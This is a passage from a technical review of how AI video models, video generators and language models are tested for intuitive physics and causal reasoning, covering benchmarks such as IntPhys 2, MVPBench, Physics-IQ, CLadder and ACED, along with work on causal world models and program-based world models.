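A five-month-old can't say whether a ball still exists after it rolls behind a screen, so psychologists measure how long the baby looks at a scene. In a violation-of-expectation test, which Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman used with five-month-olds in 1985, the baby sees two similar scenes, one physically impossible. Babies who look longer at the impossible scene probably expected something else to happen. But they might just find that scene nicer to look at, so researchers usually show them similar, ordinary scenes first.

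Researchers test video models in much the same way, with prediction error in place of looking time:

1. The model receives the first part of a video and predicts what comes next. V-JEPA predicts embeddings, while other models predict pixels.
2. The encoder turns the real next frames into embeddings.
3. The program measures the distance between the prediction and the real frames, which is the model's "surprise".
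4. The program repeats this along the whole video and averages the results.
5. It does the same for the other video in the pair. The model gets the pair right if its surprise is higher for the impossible video.

V-JEPA's surprise is its training loss calculated on future frames instead of hidden patches. Random guessing gets 50% of the pairs right. The two videos in each pair share the same objects and lighting, so a busy background should raise the surprise about equally in both. Judging a single video is harder because it requires a threshold for how much surprise is too much.

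### High scores in simple scenes

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA on three collections of such pairs without training it for the task. It got 98% right on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than networks with random weights. Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answer in words, also did little better than those networks when shown both videos and asked which was impossible.

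The untrained networks are a useful control because simple visual differences reveal the answer in some pairs. On GRASP's pairs about whether an object has enough support, untrained networks averaged 58.4% and V-JEPA 98.1%. V-JEPA also had a clear advantage on gravity in GRASP (74.9% against 55.3%) and on object permanence in IntPhys (85.7% against 51.4%). It had no reliable advantage on GRASP's pairs about solidity, collisions or constant colour. Garrido's team suggests that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a model may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact.

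Even a version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video, about 12 days of a child's waking life, scored above 70% on every property tested in IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues took this as evidence that a learner doesn't need inborn knowledge of objects, contrary to core knowledge theory. But they trained every version on the equivalent of 30 years of video, so this one went through its 128 hours about 2,000 times. The experiment shows that a general learning method can use a small variety of footage to learn to tell the videos in each pair apart, but not that babies learn the same way or that V-JEPA learned physics.

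The scores also depend on the settings. For each property, Garrido's team used the number of past frames that gave the best result. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used one fixed setting for all 2,048 of GRASP's harder pairs, and the original V-JEPA scored 50.7%. In *Rethinking JEPA* (2025), which followed Garrido's procedure, GRASP scores ranged from 53% to 73% across sizes and versions of V-JEPA. The 98% on IntPhys is therefore much stronger evidence than the 66% on GRASP.

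### Near chance in realistic scenes

Several of the same Meta researchers then built a harder test. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, used a game engine to make 1,416 realistic videos, each about ten seconds long, with shadows, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Each scene comes in four versions. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick in the way:

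| | Ball rolls straight on | Ball changes direction |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the path | Impossible | Possible |
| No brick | Possible | Impossible |

Suppose a model's surprise is always higher when the ball changes direction, because most balls in its training videos rolled straight. It gets the pair without the brick right and the pair with the brick wrong, so it scores 50%. A model whose surprise depends only on whether there is a brick can't separate the two videos in either pair. To score above 50%, a model needs a surprise measure that depends on the combination of the brick and the ball's path.

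The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column is for videos whose answers Meta keeps private.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, private set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |
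| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The gap between people and models is probably larger than the main-set scores suggest. Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. People also had to judge each video by itself, and the predictive models scored even closer to chance when they did the same.

The first column also weakens one of Garrido's conclusions. Cosmos predicts codes designed to reconstruct the image, yet it scored 85.4% on IntPhys, the simpler test. A model can therefore do well on IntPhys without V-JEPA's kind of prediction.

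Poor memory may explain some of the failures in IntPhys 2. Several of the models process only 16 frames at a time. If the frames are close together, an object may stay hidden for longer than the model's input lasts, and if they are far apart, the motion becomes jerky. A model might have learned that hidden objects persist but have no record of a particular one. That would still be a serious weakness in use, because a driving system that loses track of a cyclist behind a parked van is equally dangerous whichever the cause.

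More video doesn't seem to help much, at least with current methods. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), Su, LeGris and colleagues trained a V-JEPA model on the 472 hours of children's headcam footage in SAYCam. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, compared with 52% for a V-JEPA 2 model trained on about 3,700 times as much video and 54% for Garrido's 128-hour model. Su and colleagues suggest that a model may also need a record of its own movements and actions. That may be right, but none of the models did well enough for the differences between their scores to mean much, so the experiment can't show which training data are best.

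### Physics or patterns of motion?

An object that jumps from one place to another breaks the laws of physics, but its motion is also very rare in ordinary video. V-JEPA could detect the jump by recognising unusual motion, without any expectation about objects. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod tried to separate the two explanations in a May 2026 conference poster, *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, by transforming the videos in GRASP and IntPhys.

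Flipping a video left to right leaves it physically possible. Turning it upside down makes objects fall upwards, and playing it backwards can make a stationary ball start rolling by itself. All three changes preserve the low-level statistics of motion, such as how fast things move across the screen. If V-JEPA's surprise score reflects physical plausibility, it should rise for upside-down and backward videos involving gravity or momentum, and stay the same for mirror images.

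V-JEPA did this on GRASP. On IntPhys, where its score was near-perfect, its surprise rose for the mirror images but not for the other two. Many IntPhys events, such as an object vanishing, don't depend on gravity, which could partly explain this result, but not why a mirror image should be surprising at all. The IntPhys score therefore can't establish that V-JEPA understands physics, although the GRASP result suggests that it has learned something about gravity and inertia.

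Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found a clearer failure in V-JEPA 2. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening, and in each case the ball either stopped at the level of the platform or kept falling. Each outcome is normal in one scene and impossible in the other, because the ball should stop only if the platform is there.

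On average, V-JEPA 2's surprise was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. If researchers had tested it only with the opening, it would have seemed to understand support, but if they had used only the platform, it would have seemed to have physics backwards. The researchers also used separate scenes to choose a single cut-off for calling a video impossible. With this cut-off, accuracy was 80.7% with the opening and 27.1% with the platform, and the program wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos as impossible.

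A useful expectation about how an object will move has to change with the surroundings, so knowing how things usually move is not enough. The same falling ball should stop in one scene and continue in the other. Hristov and colleagues tested only one kind of event this way, so V-JEPA 2 may do better on others.

The surprise score may also miss knowledge that the model has. Researchers can look for this knowledge with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activations. Hristov's probe told possible from impossible IntPhys 2 videos 57.9% of the time using V-JEPA 2's activations, and 49.2% of the time using those of VideoMAE's successor. This is modest evidence that V-JEPA 2 represents something about physics.

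### Answering questions about videos

Models that produce text can take a multiple-choice test about a video, but they may not need the video to answer. Osmanli, Cheng and Gong (2026) point out in *Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* that a model can answer a question about pouring or colliding from patterns in the wording and still be unable to find where or when the event happens.

Meta's MVPBench deals with this by using minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical videos with the same question but different correct answers. For example, two clips might both show a hand pulling a cloth from under a glass, which stays upright in one and tips over in the other. The question is "What happens to the glass?" A model that relies on the wording might answer "it tips over" both times, because that is what usually happens. It would score 50% if each question counted separately, but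 MVPBench gives credit only if both answers are right, so the model scores zero. A model that uses only a single early frame also fails, because the clips look the same at that point.

*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports scores of 40.2% for the best model and 92.9% for people on this test of 55,000 questions. Credit requires correct answers for both videos in a pair, so random guessing between two options would score 25%. This rule also makes the model's score lower than its accuracy on single questions. If mistakes on the two videos were independent, the model would answer about 63% of single questions correctly, and people about 96%.

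CausalVQA uses videos of real situations to test whether models can work out what would have happened if something had been different, what will happen next, and what someone should do to reach a goal. Meta found that large models were increasingly good at describing what had happened, but still had trouble working out what might happen next or what could have happened instead.

Meta's *Leaderboard* tracks scores on MVPBench, IntPhys 2 and CausalVQA. Meta keeps the answers to some questions private so developers can't train on them. The leaderboard's 92.44% figure is the human score on the private part of IntPhys 2. Its 84.78% figure is probably the human score on CausalVQA, since Meta puts human accuracy on the three tests at roughly 85% to 95%.

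The model scores above date from 2025, before the models that learned the games of ARC-AGI-3, so they are poor evidence about the best models now. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (June 2026) still found that leading models often gave plausible but wrong answers to its 3,000 questions about physical causes. Fine-tuning models on causal explanations substantially improved their answers, so at least some of the weakness comes from a lack of suitable training.

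### Continuing a real video

Video generators can be tested on physical common sense without measuring surprise or relying on words. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) describes Physics-IQ, a test in which a model has to generate the next five seconds of a real experiment. The model receives either the first three seconds of video or only the last frame before the continuation. The test uses 66 experiments, each filmed from three angles. In one, a line of dominoes falls towards a rubber duck that blocks the rest of the line.

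The score combines four comparisons with the real video: where things move, when they move, how much movement there is at each place, and how closely the pixels match. For example, the first is

overlap = area that moves in both videos ÷ area that moves in either

If the real and generated balls each sweep across 100 squares of a grid and share 50 of them, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The team filmed every experiment twice, and the two real videos overlapped by only 0.68 on average, because no ball rolls exactly the same way twice. The team therefore set the full score of 100 at the similarity between two real recordings.

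In January 2025 the best model, VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored 10.0, the lowest of the eight entries, though its videos looked the most real. Gemini 1.5 Pro could tell Sora's videos from real footage only 55.6% of the time. In another model's video, a burning match touched water and a lit candle appeared from nowhere, though every frame was sharp and realistic.

Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between visual realism and physical accuracy, but eight entries are too few to rule one out. Sora also lost points for cutting to new camera angles, which is a failure to follow instructions rather than a mistake about physics.

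Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the test in *Physics-IQ Verified* and found more problems of this kind. Of the 198 videos, 69 had unclear descriptions and 59 contained irrelevant movement that affected the score. One description didn't make clear how fast a tennis ball left a pipe, so even a person couldn't have predicted what it would do to the rubber duck in its way. After the team fixed these problems, Wan 2.2 fell from first to third among six models. Small differences in the original scores are therefore weak evidence of which model is better at physics.

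The improvement since 2025 is too large to dismiss in this way. The best score from a single image was 22.8 in January 2025. In June 2026, *Cosmos 3* (2026) reported 43.8 for Nvidia's model, or 48.9 when a program generated several videos and picked the best. In September, *Physis-Lang* (2026) fine-tuned a smaller Cosmos 3 model, which then outperformed Google's Veo 3.1 on the corrected test.

Video generators still do worse on physics than on appearance. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) used a program to write questions about what each video should contain and to check the answers. Sora 2 and Veo 3 scored 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1 for showing the right objects, but only 0.69 and 0.68 for physics. The automatic physics scores are a rough guide, because their correlation with people's ratings was only 0.48.

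### Measuring gravity in a generated video

A program can measure the acceleration of a falling ball in a generated video and compare it with the real value, 9.81 metres per second squared. *WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by tracking the object and fitting a curve to its position. On real videos, this method gives 9.78, so it is accurate enough to show large errors in generated ones.

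They measure friction by making a block slide down a ramp at a known angle θ:

friction coefficient = (g sin θ − a) / (g cos θ)

where g is 9.81 and a is the block's measured acceleration. If the ramp slopes at 30 degrees and the block accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the coefficient is 2.9/8.5, or 0.34, which is realistic for wood.

The table shows gravity in three Cosmos models' continuations of straight drops, as an average and the spread between videos.

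| | After a filmed start | After a simulated start |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 2, 2 billion parameters | 8.9 ± 4.8 | 4.3 ± 5.1 |
| Cosmos 2, 14 billion parameters | 8.4 ± 3.5 | 4.2 ± 6.7 |
| Cosmos 2.5, 2 billion parameters | 4.8 ± 4.5 | 10.5 ± 3.9 |

Gravity in Cosmos 2's videos looks nearly right after a filmed start but is less than half the correct value after a simulated start. Cosmos 2.5 shows the opposite pattern. Because the results vary so much, the averages near 9.81 m/s² don't show that either model has learned the strength of gravity. The objects usually fall along realistic paths, so a viewer might not notice that their speed is wrong.

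Models that start from a single image did worse. In the simulated scenes, the average acceleration was 5.8 for Kling 3.0 and 1.2 for Runway Gen-4.5. Slow motion may partly explain these low values, since a single image doesn't show the intended speed and a video at half speed shows a quarter of the real acceleration. The Cosmos models start from a short video, so slow motion explains less of their error.

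The generators also tended to make unusual materials behave like average ones. In their videos, rubber and plastic usually behaved differently on the ramp, but a steel ball sank through honey almost as it did through thinner liquids. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the models rely on what is common in their training videos instead of physical laws.

Bingyi Kang and colleagues had tested that idea directly in 2024, in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* They used videos from a simple two-dimensional simulator, which let them control properties such as an object's size, mass and starting speed. According to Motamed and colleagues, the work showed that models can learn particular physical laws if they have enough data. But Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, report that larger models still failed on values outside the training range and instead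 imitated the closest training example. For example, a model that had seen only fast balls might speed up a slow one instead of keeping its speed constant.

This is strong evidence against the idea that such models learn general laws just by getting larger, because the simulator rules out camera angles and unclear instructions as explanations for failure. It is weaker evidence about commercial generators, whose training videos cover a far wider range of situations. A model trained on enough situations would rarely have to generalize beyond them, but that would take a lot of data.

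### Do the tests measure the same ability?

Noticing an impossible event in a video, answering a question about the video and generating its continuation require different skills. A person who can't draw exactly where a ball would bounce can still see at once that it shouldn't pass through a brick. Nobody has tested people on the Physics-IQ task, so its full score of 100 doesn't represent human performance. A model might fail MVPBench because it has trouble with the question or with following small movements, and it might fail Physics-IQ just because it moves the camera.

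Esmati and colleagues found good evidence that a model can contain information it doesn't use well. They ran three video generators in reverse, from a real video back to the noise it could have come from, and trained probes on the activations along the way. For the small 1.3-billion-parameter Wan model, the probes distinguished possible from impossible videos in IntPhys and InfLevel with 81% accuracy, compared with 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed video that enters the generator scored only 50%, so the information that separates the two kinds of video must arise inside the generator.

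However, the probes learned from labelled examples of impossible videos, which a model doesn't get in a surprise test. They could also have learned to recognise unusual motion, the same problem Hu's team found with V-JEPA on IntPhys. The result shows that bad output doesn't prove a model lacks information about physics, but that information may not amount to understanding.

No single score measures physical common sense. But differences in test format can't explain all the failures, because people seem to use the same knowledge whatever the format. They scored above 90% on both IntPhys 2 and MVPBench without special training for either. V-JEPA's near-perfect score on IntPhys didn't carry over to more realistic videos, even though they showed the same kinds of event.

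## Learning causes and writing models as programs

A model can predict events accurately without representing what causes them. Suppose the wind blows half the time. When it blows, a flag moves and a vase on a windowsill falls, each with probability 0.9. When it doesn't, each probability is 0.1. Apart from the wind, nothing connects the flag and the vase.

Someone who sees the flag move can be 90% sure that the wind is blowing, so the chance that the vase falls is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Moving the flag by hand reveals nothing about the wind, so the chance stays at 0.5. A model trained to use the flag's movement to predict whether the vase falls would give 0.82 in both cases, which is the best possible prediction only if nobody has touched the flag.

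The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. At the first level, seeing that a flag isn't moving suggests that there is no wind. At the second, someone holds the flag still, which has no effect on the wind, so the flag's stillness is no longer evidence of calm air. The third level covers what would have happened under different conditions, such as whether a flag that hung still would have moved if the wind had blown.

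| Level | Question | Chance of a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Association: what does one observation indicate about another? | The flag is still. Will the vase fall? | 0.18 |
| Intervention: what happens if someone sets a variable from outside? | Someone holds the flag still. Will the vase fall? | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual: what would have happened in this case if something had been different? | The flag moved and the vase fell. Would it have fallen if someone had held the flag still? | 1 |

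Even unlimited experiments can't answer some counterfactual questions. Suppose the wind blew and the vase fell, and we ask whether it would have fallen without the wind. Experiments show only that the vase falls 90% of the time in wind and 10% of the time in still air. The probability that it would have fallen anyway is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, if every fall in still air would also have happened in wind, and zero if none of them would.

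Observation alone often can't settle questions about interventions either. In a rival theory, the moving flag stirs up the wind, which then knocks over the vase. With suitable probabilities, this theory predicts the same frequency for every combination of flag, wind and vase. But it predicts that moving the flag by hand would raise the chance of the vase falling to 0.82. More recordings of the same kind would never show which theory is right, but a short experiment in which someone moves the flag would.

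An agent in reinforcement learning can do this experiment, because its own actions are interventions. A model pretrained on video mostly watches.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that for a certain class of problems, an agent cannot cope with changed conditions without causal knowledge. In these problems, someone intervenes on the situation and the agent is told what changed. The agent then observes some of the facts and makes one decision, such as a diagnosis. If it makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions are enough to reconstruct both the causal graph, which records which variables affect which, and all the probabilities.

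The proof looks for the point at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent bets on whether the vase will fall. We tell it that someone has shut out the wind with probability q, and has otherwise knocked the vase over. A perfect agent bets on a fall if q is below 5/9 and against one if q is higher. At the switching point the chance of a fall must be one half, so if p is the chance of a fall without wind,

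(1 − q) + qp = 1/2

With q = 5/9, this gives p = 0.1, which is correct. If we hold the flag still instead of shutting out the wind, the agent bets on a fall for every q below 1, so p must be 0.5. We can therefore tell from the bets that the wind matters and the flag doesn't.

The result also holds approximately for agents that make slightly worse decisions, although very weak causes may not show up. But it has demanding assumptions:

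- The agent must handle changes to every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe.
- The best decision must depend on the conditions, and the proof excludes a few finely balanced environments.
- The agent's decision must not affect the events that determine its success. This fits a weather forecast but not a medical treatment.

Richens and Everitt expected their result to hold without the last assumption. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions that affect the environment.

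No real system copes with every possible change, so the theorem doesn't show that today's models have complete causal knowledge. It is more useful as a limit on what training can achieve. If two causal graphs fit the training data equally well, no amount of computing will produce an agent that copes with every change for which the graphs lead to different decisions.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that act over many steps. It applies to environments with a finite number of situations, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and with rules that don't change. The agent must be able to pursue sequences of up to n subgoals. For each sequence, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe its choices can then estimate the probability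 P that an action leads from one situation to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for sequences of 50 subgoals and 0.02 for sequences of 1,000. In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. For example, a robot might have to choose between making a door open at most three times in ten pushes and making it open more than three times. Its choice shows which goal it is more likely to achieve, and many such choices give a close estimate of the probability that a push opens the door.

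In a test with 20 situations and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues still recovered a fairly accurate world model from these agents, and its accuracy improved as they learned to handle longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents.

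The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, and their choices may reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities. It shows only that a capable agent's choices contain the information in a world model. The agent may not use that information to plan, and may have needed an enormous amount of data to acquire it.

The two theorems together imply that coping with a changed environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a button turns on both a lamp and a fan. An agent can use the button to reach any goal involving the two without knowing whether the fan draws its power through the lamp, and needs to know this only if someone unplugs the lamp.

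### Learning to experiment by watching

Language models learn mainly from recorded text, but they are not limited to association, the first level of Pearl's causal hierarchy. Text includes reports of experiments, which describe interventions and their results. It also shows how people choose experiments, and a model can learn to choose them by imitation and apply that skill to new problems.

Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert who experimented and then used the results to reach a goal. When the agents could act for themselves, they discovered and used causal links that had not appeared in their training data. Explanations in words helped in more complex settings. The researchers still expect active learning to be more effective, and they think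 hidden common causes, like the wind, are a real difficulty for a learner that only watches.

Their result weakens the argument that a model pretrained on text can never learn about causes. But a model that has learned how to experiment must still be able to run the experiment, and a chatbot without tools can't.

### Causal questions in words

Researchers test language models on all three of Pearl's levels with CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. Its program draws a small causal graph, adds probabilities and a story, and produces a yes-or-no question with a calculated answer. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues used the program to make 9,866 new questions. GPT-3.5 scored 55.5% on them, an early GPT-4 scored 71.0%, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.7%.

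Clarke's team doubts that this improvement reflects causal reasoning. A random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, scored 86.8% using only surface features such as the question's length, certain phrases and some of the probabilities. For questions about whether an action would make something more likely, comparing the first two probabilities was nearly always enough to find the answer. For another type of question, the answer depended only on whether the wording was "affect" or "not affect".

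When the team also removed the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. Removing some or all of the probabilities made it impossible to calculate the answer, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The team thinks the models have probably learned patterns in the program's output from copies of CLadder in their training data.

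Some of the team's own results are evidence against this explanation. The random forest scored 48.6% on counterfactual questions with no element of chance, which is no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.0%. Reasoning also raised GPT-5.5's overall score from 81.4%, which would be surprising if the model only recognised familiar patterns. The missing graph may matter little because a model can often guess the causes from the story, for example when the story is about smoking and lung disease.

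Results on a similar test, CounterBench, are just as hard to interpret. Every GPT model scored about 50%, the score expected from guessing, with or without reasoning. But four small open models fine-tuned on CLadder scored between 59% and 72%. If the GPT models had learned the same shortcuts from CLadder, they should have beaten chance too.

The tests may be partly at fault. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that some CLadder questions lack necessary information, and they classify CounterBench's questions as ambiguous. They also generated their own questions about interventions and counterfactuals, but a simpler calculation from a lower level solved 57.9% of them. After they reduced this share, GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, averaged 46.1% across 18 question types.

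Corr2Cause, from 2024, tests whether a model can tell what a set of correlations implies. A hypothesis counts as valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the correlations. The PC algorithm, a standard method for finding these graphs, would handle the wind example as follows:

1. It draws a line between every pair of variables. It then removes the one between the flag and the vase, because they are independent once we know whether the wind is blowing.
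2. It checks whether the flag and the vase could both cause the wind. They can't, because knowing about the wind would then make them dependent.
3. It adds any arrowheads that the earlier steps make unavoidable. Here there are none.
4. It checks the hypothesis against every remaining graph. The wind may cause both events, the flag may cause the wind and the wind the fall, or the fall may cause the wind and the wind the flag's movement. The hypothesis "wind causes the fall" is false in the last graph, so the answer is no.

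The usual score is F1, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. GPT-4 scored 29.1 and random guessing 20.4. A fine-tuned model scored 94.7, but only 55.5 after researchers reworded the questions. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) found that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66.3 when they described the algorithm in a single prompt and 83.8 when they gave it each step as a separate prompt. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, so current models probably do better.

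In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) argue that fine-tuning and in-context learning can't reliably separate causal graphs that produce very similar data. Their proof assumes that a model's internal features barely change during training, which may not be true of real language models. Their main example is also faulty because it requires opposite answers for "wind causes both" and "flag causes wind causes fall". These graphs fit the same correlations, so any Corr2Cause question has the same answer for both. Their larger benchmark can't test the claim well because the correct answer is always "no".

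### Choosing the experiments

CLadder and Corr2Cause give a model all the evidence, while *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) makes the model collect it. In the main test, the output of a simulated system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has dropped, and the model has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a repair. It can measure the system as it runs, or change any of about 25 controls on a fresh batch of 400 units. The controls have realistic names, but the researchers assigned their effects at random, so a model can't rely on what it has read about greenhouses.

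A model's repair must achieve at least 90% of the improvement that the best repair would bring, and its explanation of the causes must be mostly correct. GPT-6 Astra met both conditions in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never did, although it scored 96% in a companion test on simple causal questions that stated which effect to measure.

A model that tried a working repair almost always recommended it. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the right dose or combination. Even Astra repaired only 6% of the systems in which two independent causes each explained part of the loss, compared with 61% of those that needed two controls to act together. Systems with two causes are probably difficult partly because fixing one cause brings only a partial recovery, so the model has to keep looking after an apparent success.

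These results are better evidence about causal learning than CLadder scores, because the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. But the comparison used only 54 systems and included no people. The models also kept only their own notes and stored data from earlier turns, which may have affected the results, since memory handling made a very large difference to Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

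### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A model may also predict motion well without learning the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in position.

Newton's law gives the force between the sun and a planet as

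F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the transformer had learned something equivalent, it should have needed only a few examples to start predicting forces. Vafa's team fine-tuned it on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

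A model can predict a planet's next position without the law of gravity, by continuing the curve of its past positions. It needs the law to answer questions about interventions, such as what would happen if the sun lost half its mass.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in the board game Othello. They took a model that had learned to predict moves and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. Its reconstructions were often wrong, but the wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The model had kept only the information about the board that its original training required.

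*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the model received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and at the start of training, neighbouring tokens were no more alike than distant ones. The model never learned an accurate map of space, so it couldn't calculate distances well. Liu's team used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to stop errors from building up.

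What the new model learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100, its activations encoded the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less accurately. With only two, the reverse was true, because two positions are enough to work out a planet's acceleration but not to draw its orbit. The version that represented ellipses made better long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone would favour representing the ellipse over the force.

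This shows that a standard transformer can represent force, which Vafa's result had left in doubt. But Liu's team chose an input of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. They also used a sun of the same mass for every orbit, so the experiment can't show whether the model would learn how force depends on mass.

### Building in objects and goals

Theory-based reinforcement learning gives the learner much more built-in knowledge. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis et al., 2021) introduces an agent called EMPA that starts with the concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals. It only has to learn each game's particular rules, such as whether touching a red square kills the player or opens a door.

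EMPA assigns a probability to each possible set of rules and updates it after every event. It explores by seeking contacts between objects whose results it can't yet predict, and it plans by simulating its actions under rules with high probability. On 90 Atari-style games, EMPA learned about as efficiently as people, usually within minutes of play.

However, it received a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, so it never had to find them in an image. The designers also wrote the language it used to express its rules, which suited the games. The experiment shows how little practice a learner needs once it has the right concepts, but not how a machine could acquire them.

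Some cognitive scientists think people are born with something similar. Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the mind contains a rough equivalent of a video game's physics engine, which calculates how objects move and collide. A physics engine takes shortcuts, such as treating a complicated object as a simple box and ignoring objects at rest. People may do the same, which would explain why their physical judgements are quick and usually good enough.

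Earlier experiments support this idea. When people judged whether a tower of blocks would fall, their answers closely matched those of a physics simulation with slight uncertainty about each block's position. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus objected in 2016 that people often reach conclusions without simulating anything. For example, people can tell that marbles will stay in a closed jar however it is shaken, without knowing how many there are or where each one goes. Mental simulation may therefore be only part of human physical reasoning.

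### Language models that write the simulator

A language model can take over some of the designers' work by writing the rules as a computer program. As in other model-based RL, the agent alternates between acting and correcting its world model, but here the corrections are edits to code:

1. The language model writes code that should predict the next situation from the current one and the action.
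2. A checker runs the code on all the agent's recorded experience and returns the cases it got wrong.
3. The language model revises the code and the checker tests it again.

A planner then uses the code to choose actions, and any surprise goes back to the language model as a new case to explain.

WorldCoder, which Hao Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns by writing its model of the environment as a program. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), it needed less experience and could adapt to a new environment by editing its code. If a game introduces a locked door, for example, WorldCoder can add a rule about keys and leave the rest of the program alone. A neural world model would usually need more training, which might damage what it had already learned.

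Kevin Ellis's group at Cornell, which had also built WorldCoder, published PoE-World in 2025. Instead of one long program, the language model writes many small ones that each describe a single regularity, such as "the ball bounces off the paddle". The system combines their predictions by multiplication:

P(next situation) ∝ p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × …

Each p is one program's probability for that situation, and each w is a weight learned from the recordings. If two programs with weights of 1 give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 for a bounce, the products are 0.48 for a bounce and 0.08 for no bounce, so the combined probability of a bounce is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86. A program that keeps failing gets a low weight and has little effect. The system learned usable models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from a small amount of play, though it also worked with lists of objects instead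 of images.

A language model can also work from written rules. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a 2025 system by Lehrach and colleagues that turned the rules of a game into Python code, which a standard planning program could use to look ahead. The planner chooses the moves, so the language model doesn't have to play well. GPT-6 Astra did something similar on ARC-AGI-3 when it wrote programs to navigate a maze.

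*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) argues that programs avoid the main weakness of learned world models, whose prediction errors limit how well an agent can plan. A program produces the same result each time and takes little compute to run, and people can read its rules. But it can still be wrong, because the checker compares it only with recorded cases. If nobody had ever touched the flag, a program in which the flag stirs up the wind would pass every test. The agent still has to choose actions that would expose the mistake.

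These systems need few examples because their language model was pretrained on trillions of tokens, including text about keys, doors and gravity and many programs for games. Their efficiency is therefore an example of a trained model learning quickly. Pretraining supplied the kind of knowledge that EMPA's designers built in. In the systems that start from lists of objects, someone else also decides what counts as an object.

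### Where programs break down

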